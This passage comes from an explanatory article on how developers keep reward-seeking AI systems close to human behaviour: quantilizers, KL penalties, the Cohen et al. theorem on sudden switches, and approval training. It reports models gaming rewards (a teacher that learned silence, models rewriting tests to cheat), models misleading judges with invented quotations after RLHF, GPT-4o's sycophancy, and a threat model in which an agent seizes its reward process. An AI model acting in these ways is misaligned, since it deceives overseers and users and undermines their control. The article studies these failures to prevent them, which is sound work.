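Ignoring constants, a million decisions would need about 32,000 questions when n is 1, but about 530,000 when n is 10. Describing an email would take far more than ten numbers. Plaut and colleagues suggest that an initial set of recorded examples could greatly reduce the need to ask. They also say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, because it takes a lot of computation and requires a perfect measure of how similar two situations are. A legal threat may share nearly all its words with a routine invoice reminder, so an assistant that measured similarity by wording could fail to ask for help when it most needed it.

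### What neural networks do far from their training data

Most neural networks in use have no list of candidate models and no built-in measure of distance. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that a network's predictions often move towards one constant answer as inputs become less like the training data. This answer is usually close to the best guess the network could make without seeing the input. For a network that sorts pictures into ten equally common categories, that guess is 10% for each. Many researchers had expected networks to make erratic and overconfident predictions on unfamiliar inputs.

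Kang and colleagues tested this on eight datasets, mostly images but also product reviews. They trained networks on one kind of data and tested them on another, such as photographs and then sketches, or clear faces and then blurred ones. To measure how unfamiliar the test data was, they trained a separate small network to tell it apart from the training data. The more easily the small network could do this, the closer the main network's predictions tended to be to the constant guess. The pattern appeared with several network designs and three training objectives.

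The explanation seems to be that the signal from an unfamiliar input shrinks as it passes through the network. Each layer multiplies the signal from the previous layer by a grid of learned numbers, then adds fixed numbers that are the same for every input. Training shapes the grids to respond to patterns that are common in the training data. An unfamiliar input contains fewer of these patterns, so each layer passes on a weaker signal, and the output depends mostly on the fixed numbers. When Kang and colleagues calculated the output from the fixed numbers alone, it was close to the best constant guess.

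Kang and colleagues also found exceptions. Images deliberately altered to fool a network produced stronger signals and moved its predictions away from the constant. Any system that searches for high scores may find similar inputs. Another exception was a network that estimated people's ages from photographs. Blurring the faces moved its estimates towards the constant, but adding speckled noise made it predict higher ages. They suspect that it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. They don't yet know in general when the pattern holds.

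### Making caution the default

A constant guess is safe only if it leads to a safe action. An assistant whose most common email is a cheerful acknowledgement might send one to the lawyer, which is a competence error. Kang and colleagues show how developers can choose a better default. They gave an image classifier the option to abstain, and scored it +1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common categories, always giving the same answer earns on average

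0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5

Abstaining earns 0, so it is the best choice for a network that knows nothing about the input.

Kang and colleagues then compared two ways of training a network on four image datasets. One network learned to predict the score of each option, including abstaining, and took the option with the highest prediction. The other, an ordinary classifier, learned to name the correct category. The two earned similar scores on familiar images. As the images became less familiar, the score-predicting network abstained more often and increasingly outscored the classifier, which almost never abstained. Abstaining was never the correct category in the classifier's training data, so its constant guess gave abstaining no weight. The score-predicting network also came fairly close to a benchmark that Kang and colleagues had tuned using the unfamiliar images.

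The method depends on the scores and on how often each action succeeds in the training data. Suppose that 95% of the email assistant's recorded replies went well. With the same scores, replying earns an average of

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−4) = 0.75

Asking the manager earns 0, so the assistant now replies by default, even to the legal threat. To make it ask by default, the developers would have to penalise a bad reply by more than 19 points. A penalty that large would also make the assistant ask about ordinary messages unless it was more than 95% sure of its reply.

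### How often language models guess

Chatbots can already say that they don't know something, but some developers have trained them to do this much better than others have. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models independently, introduced a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. The firm argued that a test with no penalty for wrong answers encourages models to attempt every question, and encourages laboratories to train them to do so. The main score on AA-Omniscience rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and gives zero for declining to answer.

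Artificial Analysis (2026) also reports what it calls a hallucination rate. Of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, this is the share where it gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. In September, the firm reported that OpenAI had cut its rate from 92% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra, at the maximum effort setting.

Rates also vary widely between developers. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a rate of 48%, according to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning*. In a later ranking by Artificial Analysis, xAI's Grok 4.20 had the lowest rate, at 17%. These differences suggest that frequent guessing is avoidable in language models.

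A model can have a high rate and still answer most questions correctly. If it answers 60% of questions correctly and has a rate of 50%, it answers 20% of all questions wrongly and declines the other 20%. A low rate isn't enough on its own, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%.

The test also makes caution easier than it would be for an email assistant. Each item is a direct question, and the model only has to judge whether it knows the answer. The email assistant has to pick out the legal threat from hundreds of routine messages and recognize, without being prompted, that it should ask for help.

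## Reward-seeking systems kept close to an imitator

An imitator that asks for help can do a job only about as well as the person who helps it. To get better work, developers usually give the system a score to aim for. Ryan Carey, an AI safety researcher, thought Christiano's robustness argument was weak for such systems. In a comment hosted on Arbital, he agreed that a system might be safe if it samples from roughly the range of things people do, because actions close to good ones might also be good. But he expected a system that optimises over possible actions to find unforeseen extreme cases, some of which could easily be catastrophic.

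When an imitator assigns probabilities to replies, the first step of Christiano's argument means only that a disastrous reply gets a low probability, which is rarely zero. A search for the highest score can find such a reply however unlikely it is, so researchers have looked for ways to let a system seek a high score while limiting how far it moves from the imitator.

### Picking at random from the best few per cent

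Jessica Taylor proposed a compromise called a *quantilizer*. It starts from a trusted base distribution, such as the replies the manager might send, weighted by how likely each one is. It ranks these replies by expected score, keeps the top-scoring ones that make up a fraction q of the total probability, and picks one at random using the same weights. If q is 1, this is plain imitation. As q approaches zero, the quantilizer picks the highest-scoring reply the manager might conceivably send.

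With q = 0.01, the quantilizer throws away 99% of the probability and multiplies the rest by 100, so that it adds up to 1 again. No reply can therefore become more than 100 times as likely as before:

P(quantilizer chooses a) ≤ P(base chooses a) / q

The same limit applies to expected harm. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the research institute where Taylor worked, adds that no other method with this limit on harm achieves a higher expected score. Its example is a system meant to reduce cancer rates, which could do so by making another fatal illness more common. People would hardly ever do that, so a quantilizer is unlikely to either, even if the score is high.

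Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that the manager would send a letter that ruins the firm. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer's chance of sending it is at most one in 10,000. But developers have to use an imitator in place of the manager's true probabilities. When the imitator faces its first legal threat, it may be unsure enough to give the ruinous letter a probability of one in 1,000. The bound then rises to one in ten, even though the manager is no more likely to send the letter and the quantilizer is working as designed.

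MIRI also warns that quantilizers behave poorly when they make many decisions in a row. If the assistant quantilizes each email separately with q = 0.01, a scheme that takes three emails can become a million (100³) times more likely.

Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, showed that the guarantee also depends on what the score leaves out. It holds if the true value of an action can fall far below its score but cannot rise far above it. The guarantee can fail if the score ignores both the manager's reckless discounts, which lose a fortune, and the friendly phone calls that win the money back, because a quantilizer might keep the discounts and drop the calls. If the hidden gains and losses have no limit, only pure imitation has any guarantee.

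Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In the first, a car was meant to reach a finish line but scored points for being far to the right, so a system trained only on the score parked on the right-hand hill. In the second, a hopping robot scored points for leaning forward, and fell over. The third was a pinball game in which a system could trap the ball between two bumpers and collect points indefinitely, which Carey counted as cheating.

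The quantilizers learned from people's attempts at each of the three tasks, and they did better on the true objective than the pure score-seekers in all of them. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 was substantially better than plain imitation at hopping, but the quantilizers were somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. The theory gave a guarantee only for pinball.

The later online post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* gives a more pessimistic view of using a language model as the base. It argues that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful, and that quantilizing takes a lot of computation for the advantage it brings.

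### What a KL penalty allows

Developers of language models more often use the KL penalty, which charges the trained model for moving away from its starting point. This penalty has a simple ideal solution, which *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets as an update on evidence. The starting model supplies the initial probabilities, and the score plays the part of the evidence:

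new probability = old probability × e^(score/β) / Z

Here β is the strength of the penalty and Z rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on training image generators, shows that the relative odds of any two outputs change by a factor of e^(difference in score/β).

A quantilizer can make a reply at most 1/q times as likely as it was under the imitator, but here the factor grows exponentially with the score. Suppose β is 0.1 and the reward model mistakenly scores paying the £40,000 claim one point higher than any other reply. The odds of paying rise by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. If the imitator gave paying a one-in-a-million chance, the trained assistant pays about 2% of the time. If uncertainty in the imitator raised that chance to one in 1,000, the assistant pays about 96% of the time.

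Developers can also set a fixed budget for the KL divergence, often measured in *nats*, the unit based on natural logarithms. If the imitator would do something with probability p, an assistant that always does it uses log(1/p) nats. A budget of 10 nats is therefore enough for the assistant to always do something that the imitator would do about once in 22,000 times.

### Close to the imitator but far from the person

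The most detailed criticism of this method is *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, by Cohen, Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Its title is the instruction that the KL penalty is meant to enforce. Cohen and colleagues first point out that the penalty keeps the agent close to the imitator, while developers want the agent to stay close to the person being imitated.

Suppose the manager would never pay the claim, while the imitator gives paying a probability of one in 1,000, and the trained assistant pays half the time. Then

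KL(manager‖imitator) = log(1/0.999) ≈ 0.001

KL(assistant‖imitator) = 0.5 · log(0.5/0.001) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.999) ≈ 2.8

KL(assistant‖manager) = infinite

The imitator is excellent by the usual training standard and the assistant is well within a budget of 10 nats, yet the assistant regularly does something the manager would never do. Unlike ordinary distance, KL divergence allows two things that are both near a third to be far from each other. Training an imitator makes only KL(manager‖imitator) small.

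Other common measures are worse. For example, the *total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. If developers limited it to 0.01, the assistant could pay the claim 1% of the time even if the imitator were perfect and had zero probability of paying it, whereas a finite KL budget would prevent this.

### Why a good imitator cannot rule out a sudden change

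Cohen and colleagues prove that even an ideal learner has a version of the problem behind the one-in-1,000 figure, so better training would not fully remove it. They study *Solomonoff induction*, a theoretical method of prediction that considers every computer program that could be generating the data. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 2^−n, so each extra bit halves its weight. The method then updates the weights in the same way as the pessimistic imitator.

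Their main theorem is about the moment when something happens for the first time, such as the assistant's first legal threat. Call this event E. For any target score below the best achievable one, there is a policy that beats the target and satisfies

KL(policy‖imitator) < K(E) + K(U) + K(s) + d bits

K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that performs a given task. For K(E) the task is recognising the event, and for K(U) it is calculating the score. For K(s) it is producing a number used to determine when the search has found a good enough policy. The constant d, which Cohen and colleagues expect to be small, covers fixed code for searching and for Bayes' rule. The budget covers the rest of the agent's life, however long that is.

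The proof works like this:

1. Take any program that predicts the manager. There is a slightly longer one that makes the same predictions until E happens and from then on predicts whatever earns a high score.
2. The extra code takes Δ bits, where Δ is the sum on the right-hand side above. The longer program therefore starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original.
3. Until E happens, the two programs make identical predictions, so no amount of past data changes this ratio.
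4. When E happens, programs that switch to seeking a high score hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight. The imitator therefore gives any series of high-scoring actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that a true score-seeker would give it.
5. An agent that really does seek a high score from then on therefore spends at most Δ bits.

In the email example, the archive is equally consistent with "the manager is careful" and "the manager is careful until the first legal threat, and then does whatever scores highest". The second hypothesis is odd but short to describe. An imitator that weighs the evidence correctly gives it a low probability but cannot rule it out.

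Suppose Δ is 30 bits. The imitator then gives the switch a weight of at least about one in a billion. One bit is about 0.69 nats, so the whole change amounts to at most 20.8 nats. (The published theorem divides by log 2 where it should multiply, which with natural logarithms gives a looser limit of about 43 nats. The proof supports the smaller figure.) Over a million actions after the switch, the average is about 0.00002 nats per action, so a developer who watched only that average would see almost no sign of the change. A real program for recognising events and searching for high scores would probably need many more than 30 bits, but even 3,000 bits would average only about 0.002 nats per action.

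The penalty for departing from the imitator stays low because the imitator keeps updating its predictions. The agent incurs most of the penalty in its first few unusual actions. After that, the imitator predicts more strange behaviour because its history shows that the "manager" has started behaving strangely. Breaking the pattern of human behaviour at random incurs a far larger penalty. A thousand unrelated actions, each with a probability of one in ten, would add up to about 2,300 nats.

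The agent can copy the imitator, using none of its allowed deviation, until something simple and new occurs, and then use all of it. The event doesn't have to be dramatic.

Cohen and colleagues rely on an argument separate from the theorem to conclude that a high-scoring policy is harmful. They argue that a capable agent could permanently secure nearly the maximum reward by taking control of the process that rewards it and stopping people from interfering. They assume a setting in which only such strategies come close to the maximum, and an agent clever enough to find them. If maximizing the score is harmless, the theorem gives no reason for concern.

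### Why more data helps so slowly

The amount of training data does not appear in the bound. More data helps only because more simple events have already happened, so the next new event takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues suggest comparing the simplest new thing that happened to you last month with the simplest new thing that happened in your second month of life.

The arrival of a particular moment is always a new event. Picking out one message by number takes about 20 bits among the first million messages and about 40 bits among the first trillion. A million times more data therefore adds only about 20 bits, or 14 nats, to the information needed to specify a switch at the next message. Some large numbers, such as a trillion, are also much easier to describe than their neighbours. Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows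 more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

That event may be very far away, however. An assistant that the firm replaces every year will never reach its trillionth message. In practice, ordinary surprises are more of a worry. Cohen and colleagues point out that self-driving cars keep meeting new road conditions despite being trained on enormous datasets.

### A teacher that learned to say nothing

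Cohen and colleagues also trained a real language model, the base version of Mixtral-8x7B. This open model had been pretrained but had no later training in how to behave. The agent played a teacher talking to a student, who was played by the unmodified Mixtral model. A small separate network rated how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent's reward was the sum of these ratings. Each conversation ended after 256 *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words.

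They first tried the usual fixed penalty per token but could not get it to work. The agent either found a strategy whose reward outweighed the penalty, or learned nothing because the penalty was too strong. So they built a network that could not exceed a set KL budget for the whole conversation and let it choose when to use that budget. They ran three experiments with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it learned to earn much less reward than the others.

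When allowed 20 nats of divergence from Mixtral, the teacher learned to say nothing at all. The student then said nothing either, and the rating network gave an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. Silence takes up few tokens, so the teacher could fit many of these scores into one conversation. It even switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more. Nearly all the divergence came in the first few turns, because once both speakers had been silent for a while, Mixtral also predicted more silence. An allowance of 10 nats was not enough for complete silence, but the teacher used most of it to move in that direction.

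GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model that took no part in the conversations, then compared pairs of transcripts. It judged the original model's teaching better than the 20-nat agent's in 88.7% of comparisons, and better than the 10-nat agent's in 84.7%. When Cohen and colleagues doubled the length of the conversations but kept the same total divergence budget, empty replies were about as common as before with 10 nats and more common with 20, even though the average divergence per token had halved. They recommend that developers monitor the total divergence.

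This is an exploited error in the sense used earlier. The rating network scored silence as moderately good, and the search found that error. A budget of 10 nats allows behaviour that the imitator would show about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly say nothing to a student who had just said "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent was further from the people who wrote the training data than from Mixtral, as the theory predicts. But they are guessing about the data and did not measure it.

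The experiment also does not test one step of the theory. The theorem relies on the fact that a short program can describe "do whatever scores highest". Silence is also simple, but for a different reason, and a model could find it without searching for reward in general. Cohen and colleagues say they did not verify this step, and that both Mixtral and their training process were too weak to show the full failure.

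### Whether real networks are humble enough

The theorem assumes an imitator that becomes properly uncertain in new situations. Cohen and colleagues cite an argument by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that neural networks generalise well because they have roughly the same bias towards short programs as Solomonoff induction. But some networks are confident in new situations when they should be uncertain.

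Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, trained networks to copy experts at tasks such as opening a door with a simulated robot hand. Each network predicted an average action and how much the expert's action might vary around it. In situations unlike the demonstrations, the predicted variation fell almost to zero, even though the predictions were least reliable there. A KL penalty towards such an imitator therefore becomes very large in unfamiliar situations and pushes the agent towards the imitator's bad guesses.

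For these robots, the penalty was too strict in new situations. Rudner and colleagues fixed this by using a different type of imitator, which becomes more uncertain the further a situation is from the demonstrations, and the agents then learned much better. This remedy is awkward for safety because the same uncertainty lets a reward-seeking agent do things the expert never would.

Language models choose from a list of tokens and give each one some probability, so they are closer to the theorem's imitator than the robot controllers are. There is also good evidence that reinforcement learning can amplify rare behavior that a language model has learned by imitation. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models arithmetic puzzles as two computer files, one for the answer and one containing the test. A model could solve the puzzle or rewrite the test so that any answer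 passed. They first fine-tuned models on about 15,600 examples from OpenAI's o4-mini, which had cheated in 1.2% of them.

After this fine-tuning, the models hardly ever cheated. They were then trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded passing the test, and one model went from cheating on 1.2% of the puzzles to cheating on 96%. Without the examples, only two of the eight models that Khalifa and colleagues tried had learned to cheat. Raising the cheating rate from 1.2% to 96% requires a KL divergence of only about 4 nats per puzzle, well within the smaller of the Mixtral budgets.

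Some models were less prone to cheat, and Llama 3.1-8B almost never did, even after seeing the examples. Because o4-mini had cheated, an accurate imitator should have given cheating some probability, so the result supports the claim that reinforcement learning can exploit small probabilities, but not the stronger claim that imitators will assign such probabilities to things their demonstrators never do. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), a paper on faulty rewards, lists several other studies in which reinforcement learning amplified behaviour that a model already had.

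A theorem about which policies fit within a KL budget can't be used to predict which of them training will find, because that also depends on how training proceeds. Some developers periodically reset the KL penalty, so that it measures distance from the current model instead of the original one. In theory, a run with k such stages should produce the same policy as a single run with a penalty k times weaker. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that the reward model's scores were similar, but that the true reward was significantly higher with resets.

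### Staying close to a pessimistic imitator

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with the pessimistic one, which is never more likely than the person to choose an action itself, provided that the true model is among the plausible ones. The KL divergence grows when the second distribution gives less probability to what the agent does, so

KL(agent‖pessimistic imitator) ≥ KL(agent‖person)

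Any agent that stays within a given budget relative to the pessimistic imitator therefore stays within the same budget relative to the person. The agent will never do anything the person would never do. Cohen and colleagues sum up the new rule as "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

The size of the budget still matters for things the person might do very rarely. A budget of 10 nats would let an agent do something about 76% of the time even if the person's true probability of doing it was one in a million. A budget of 1 nat would still let the agent do it about 9.5% of the time. The remedy completely rules out only acts that the person would never commit.

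It also has a practical drawback, because the agent has to stop and ask whenever the plausible models disagree completely. The pessimistic imitator still needs a practical approximation. Cohen and colleagues suggest using several models trained side by side, but are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, unless a strong argument shows that the models cover all the relevant possibilities.

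Readers on the forum LessWrong had a more basic complaint about the work of Cohen and colleagues. One said the plan works only until you want an AI to do something you couldn't do yourself. Another argued that people can often recognise a good result, such as a cure for malaria, even if the steps towards it are nothing like what they would have done. Cohen and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They hope for performance that is decently superhuman and not catastrophic, and say they have no plan for achieving the very best performance.

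Other researchers have tried to repair the score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, still treats a limit on drift from a trusted model as a central defence, but concludes that developers also need better rewards, because weaker optimisation does not fix an unreliable score. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes a reward model trained to avoid overrating unfamiliar answers. The KL penalty greatly improved results with an ordinary reward model, but the system did better without the penalty when it used the pessimistic one.

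*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) uses the difficulty behind the main theorem to make an agent safer. The agent seeks reward directly and has no imitator to stay close to. Its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it starts out believing that they could fall as low as −L, where L is a very large number. After a long run of good rewards, it believes it has little to gain from trying something new and far more to lose. When a simple event happens for the first time, the agent cannot rule out that disaster will follow, just as the ideal imitator could not rule out a sudden change in the manager. If its expected reward drops too low, a trusted mentor takes over.

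Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is large enough, only a mentor, and never the reward-seeking part of the agent, can be the first to bring about a given simple event. The required L doubles with each extra bit in the event's description, so an event that takes 30 bits to describe needs an L of about a billion times some constant. They also prove that the agent learns to do at least about as well as its best mentor while handing control to mentors less and less often.

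Like Solomonoff induction, this agent is impossible to compute exactly. It also treats good surprises like bad ones, so it would avoid being the first to achieve something its mentors could not. And it might build a successor without the same restraint, and a mentor who later took over might be unable to stop that successor.

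## Assistants trained to win human approval

For most chatbots, the score used to train the model beyond the imitation model it started from comes at least partly from people's ratings. Christiano's Arthur also relied on ratings, but the two methods work differently, and most of the experimental evidence is about the kind of training that chatbots get.

### Approval now and approval later

Suppose the email assistant writes a weekly report for the manager and could leave out all the complaints. An approval-directed agent predicts what the manager would think of that plan now, and the manager would hate it, which counts against the omission. But if developers train the assistant on the ratings its reports receive, the manager gives a rating after reading a cheerful report with no complaints, so the training rewards the omission.

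Demski (2018) reached this distinction in *Stable Pointers to Value II* by considering *wireheading*, where an agent tampers with the source of its reward instead of doing its task. An ordinary reward-seeker predicts its future reward, so it gains from tampering. One fix is for the agent to score its plans with its current goal, so that rewriting the goal looks like a bad plan. But if the goal is for a person to like the result, the agent can still manipulate the person, which Demski calls the hard problem of wireheading. Approval-direction applies the same fix to the person's judgement, scoring each action by what the person thinks of it now.

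The two problems Byrnes raised in March 2026, misjudged plans and unfamiliar ideas, come from replacing the real overseer with a learned one. Byrnes estimates that an AI doing useful amounts of work would need billions or trillions of plan evaluations, which is too many for the real overseer, so developers can't avoid the replacement. An AI inventing new nanotechnology might run into the problem of unfamiliar ideas by considering a line of physics its overseer has never heard of. Demski had earlier described this problem differently, asking how such an agent could compete with systems that plan ahead. The two versions are close, since an overseer who can't follow a plan has little reason to approve its first step.

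Byrnes thinks people sometimes work like approval-directed agents. For example, someone may take pride in being honest because a person they admire values honesty. They usually won't trick that person into thinking they are honest, because even considering the trick feels shameful. Byrnes doesn't know yet whether this can be turned into a safe AI design.

More ratings may not make the learned overseer more accurate. Demski imagines people teaching a system what bridge-building is by labelling examples. The concept "whatever the labellers marked as bridge-building" will always fit the labels at least as well as actual bridge-building does. Likewise, "a reply that raters mark as good" will always fit the ratings at least as well as "a good reply" does. The two differ only where raters make mistakes, and in those cases the ratings support the wrong one.

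### How far a learned judge can be pushed

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how quickly optimising for a reward model's scores exposes the model's errors. Human ratings cost too much for so many measurements, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and they trained much smaller reward models to predict its choices. They then optimised GPT-3 models against the smaller reward models and scored the results with the gold model.

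Predicted approval kept rising. The gold score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell. Writing d for the square root of KL(new‖old), Gao and colleagues fitted two curves:

best of n drafts: gold score = d · (α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (α − β·log d)

Here α reflects how much optimisation helps at first, and β how fast the errors catch up. The starting model's average score counts as zero. For the best of n drafts, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the email assistant would do as follows:

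| Drafts compared | KL divergence (nats) | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 0 |

By the last row, the assistant would do just as well to send its first draft. In the formula for drafts, the gain falls to zero at four times the peak's KL divergence, whatever α and β are. For reinforcement learning, it falls to zero at about 7.4 times. Gao and colleagues chose the formula for drafts using data on up to 1,000 of them, and it still fit at 60,000.

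Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true quality mostly to replies unlike those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, for example, a reward model may learn that longer is better without limit. Optimisation then creates a distribution shift by producing answers longer than any in those comparisons. Random noise in the reward model would not explain the fall, because under fairly mild assumptions it makes true quality rise more slowly than predicted quality but never reverses the rise.

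Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A larger assistant gained less from optimisation than a smaller one but did not exploit the reward model more, and its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The KL penalty had the same effect as stopping the training early and did not improve the gold score at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

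Fresh ratings should help more. Suppose developers cover the same total distance d in k rounds, and train a new reward model on new ratings before each one. Each round then contributes (d/k) · (α − β·log(d/k)), and k of them add up to

d · (α − β·log d + β·log k)

The gain over a single round is β·d·log k, assuming that α and β stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up. This formula must fail at some number of rounds.

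Developers can also train a model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve found for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, using GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for true quality. Correcting for length did not fix overoptimization and may have made it worse.

In Gao's experiment the gold model is right by definition, but real raters can be wrong. A reward model that predicted their ratings perfectly would also reward answers that fool them into approving.

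### Judges who run out of time

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with human judges. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a story of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. Both tasks have known correct answers, so the researchers could check whether the judges were right.

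For the stories, the researchers trained one model against a reward model built for the task and another against a general one built from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For the programs, a pilot study had found that people mostly check code by writing a few simple tests, so the researchers scored each program on whether it passed the two easiest tests available. Then 35 people judged the story answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. The judges earned more for judging correctly and did not know which version of the model they were looking at.

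| | Stories, task-specific reward model | Stories, general reward model | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in share of outputs judges approved (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Judges' error rate, before and after training | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that judges accepted, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The judges of the programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's code and wrote slightly more tests for it, so they were making an effort to check it.

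Before this training, the model's wrong answers were often easy to spot, for instance because an argument began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were consistent and backed by invented quotations and statistics. Its wrong programs became harder to read, so judges relied on tests, and these programs could pass every test a judge wrote. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It had almost perfectly identified flawed code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but did little better than chance here.

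The story results need a large correction. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that training had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to settle the question. The reward model received only the question, the two answers and the argument, without any of the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but had no way to check whether it was correct.

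Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the general reward model, but gave both networks the full story, used a newer model, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they removed the stories but kept the other changes, the model learned little beyond guessing, so access to the facts accounts for most of the gain. They did not repeat the part with human judges. Wen's team told them that it had deliberately limited the information because real evaluators also work with limited information.

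The story figures are therefore evidence about training against a judge who cannot see the facts, and only weak evidence about approval training in general. The programming figures are somewhat safer to generalize from, although that training also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code. Still, judges who lack the facts are common, such as a manager who has a 300-page contract but reads only a one-page summary.

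### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

*Sycophancy* is telling people what they want to hear at the expense of the truth or their interests. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. In its first statement on the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

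*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked good alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings probably favoured agreeable replies.

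OpenAI's tests before the release did not catch this. Automated evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it, but those trials relied on measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and side-by-side preferences, so they could miss the same problems as the new training signal. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the evaluations and user trials looked good, and later called this the wrong decision.

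By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. In its first statement, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". After the rollback, it added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when user trials look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testers and planned an optional early trial for volunteers.

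Compared with the story experiment, this is better evidence that approval training can go wrong in ordinary use. Chandna and colleagues, who doubt that experiment, accept that training on users' feedback has produced misleading behaviour in real products. They distinguish it from training on the judgements of hired raters, who usually have no stake in the conversation. A user who presses thumbs-up is reacting to advice about their own life.

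### How a slight preference becomes a strong habit

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains how biased comparisons produce a biased reward model, which then makes the assistant more agreeable. A small bias can have a large effect. Suppose that when a user is wrong, raters prefer a reply that agrees with the user over one that doesn't in 55% of comparisons. Under the standard formula for reward models, the agreeing reply scores about 0.2 points higher. With a KL penalty of strength 0.1, ideal training multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4. An assistant that agreed with mistaken users 40% of the time before training would then agree with them about 83% of the time.

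According to the summary in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the direction of the change depends on whether agreement and reward go together among the starting model's replies. If agreeing replies score lower on average, because raters usually notice the mistake, the same training makes the assistant less sycophantic. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proposes a constraint that stops agreement from rising above its starting level, while keeping the model as close as possible to what unconstrained training would have produced. The constraint doesn't remove the sycophancy already present, so the assistant in the example would still agree with mistaken users 40% of the time.

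Researchers disagree about where that habit comes from. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), whose title makes its position fairly plain, measures models at successive stages of training in three ways:

- how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back
- how often it repeats the user's own opinion on philosophy, politics or language technology
- how often it protects the user's self-image when it shouldn't

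A model could do well on one of these and badly on another. When the behaviour first appears also matters. A model that gives in to users before any training on ratings may have learned this by imitating people, who often agree with each other out of politeness.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reviews earlier measurements, including one in which larger models more often repeated the answer a user preferred. It also cites an analysis in which Moore and colleagues found high rates of sycophantic messages in the chat logs of people who had suffered psychological harm. Those logs come from a selected group, so they can't be used to estimate how common the problem is among users generally or to establish that flattery caused the harm.

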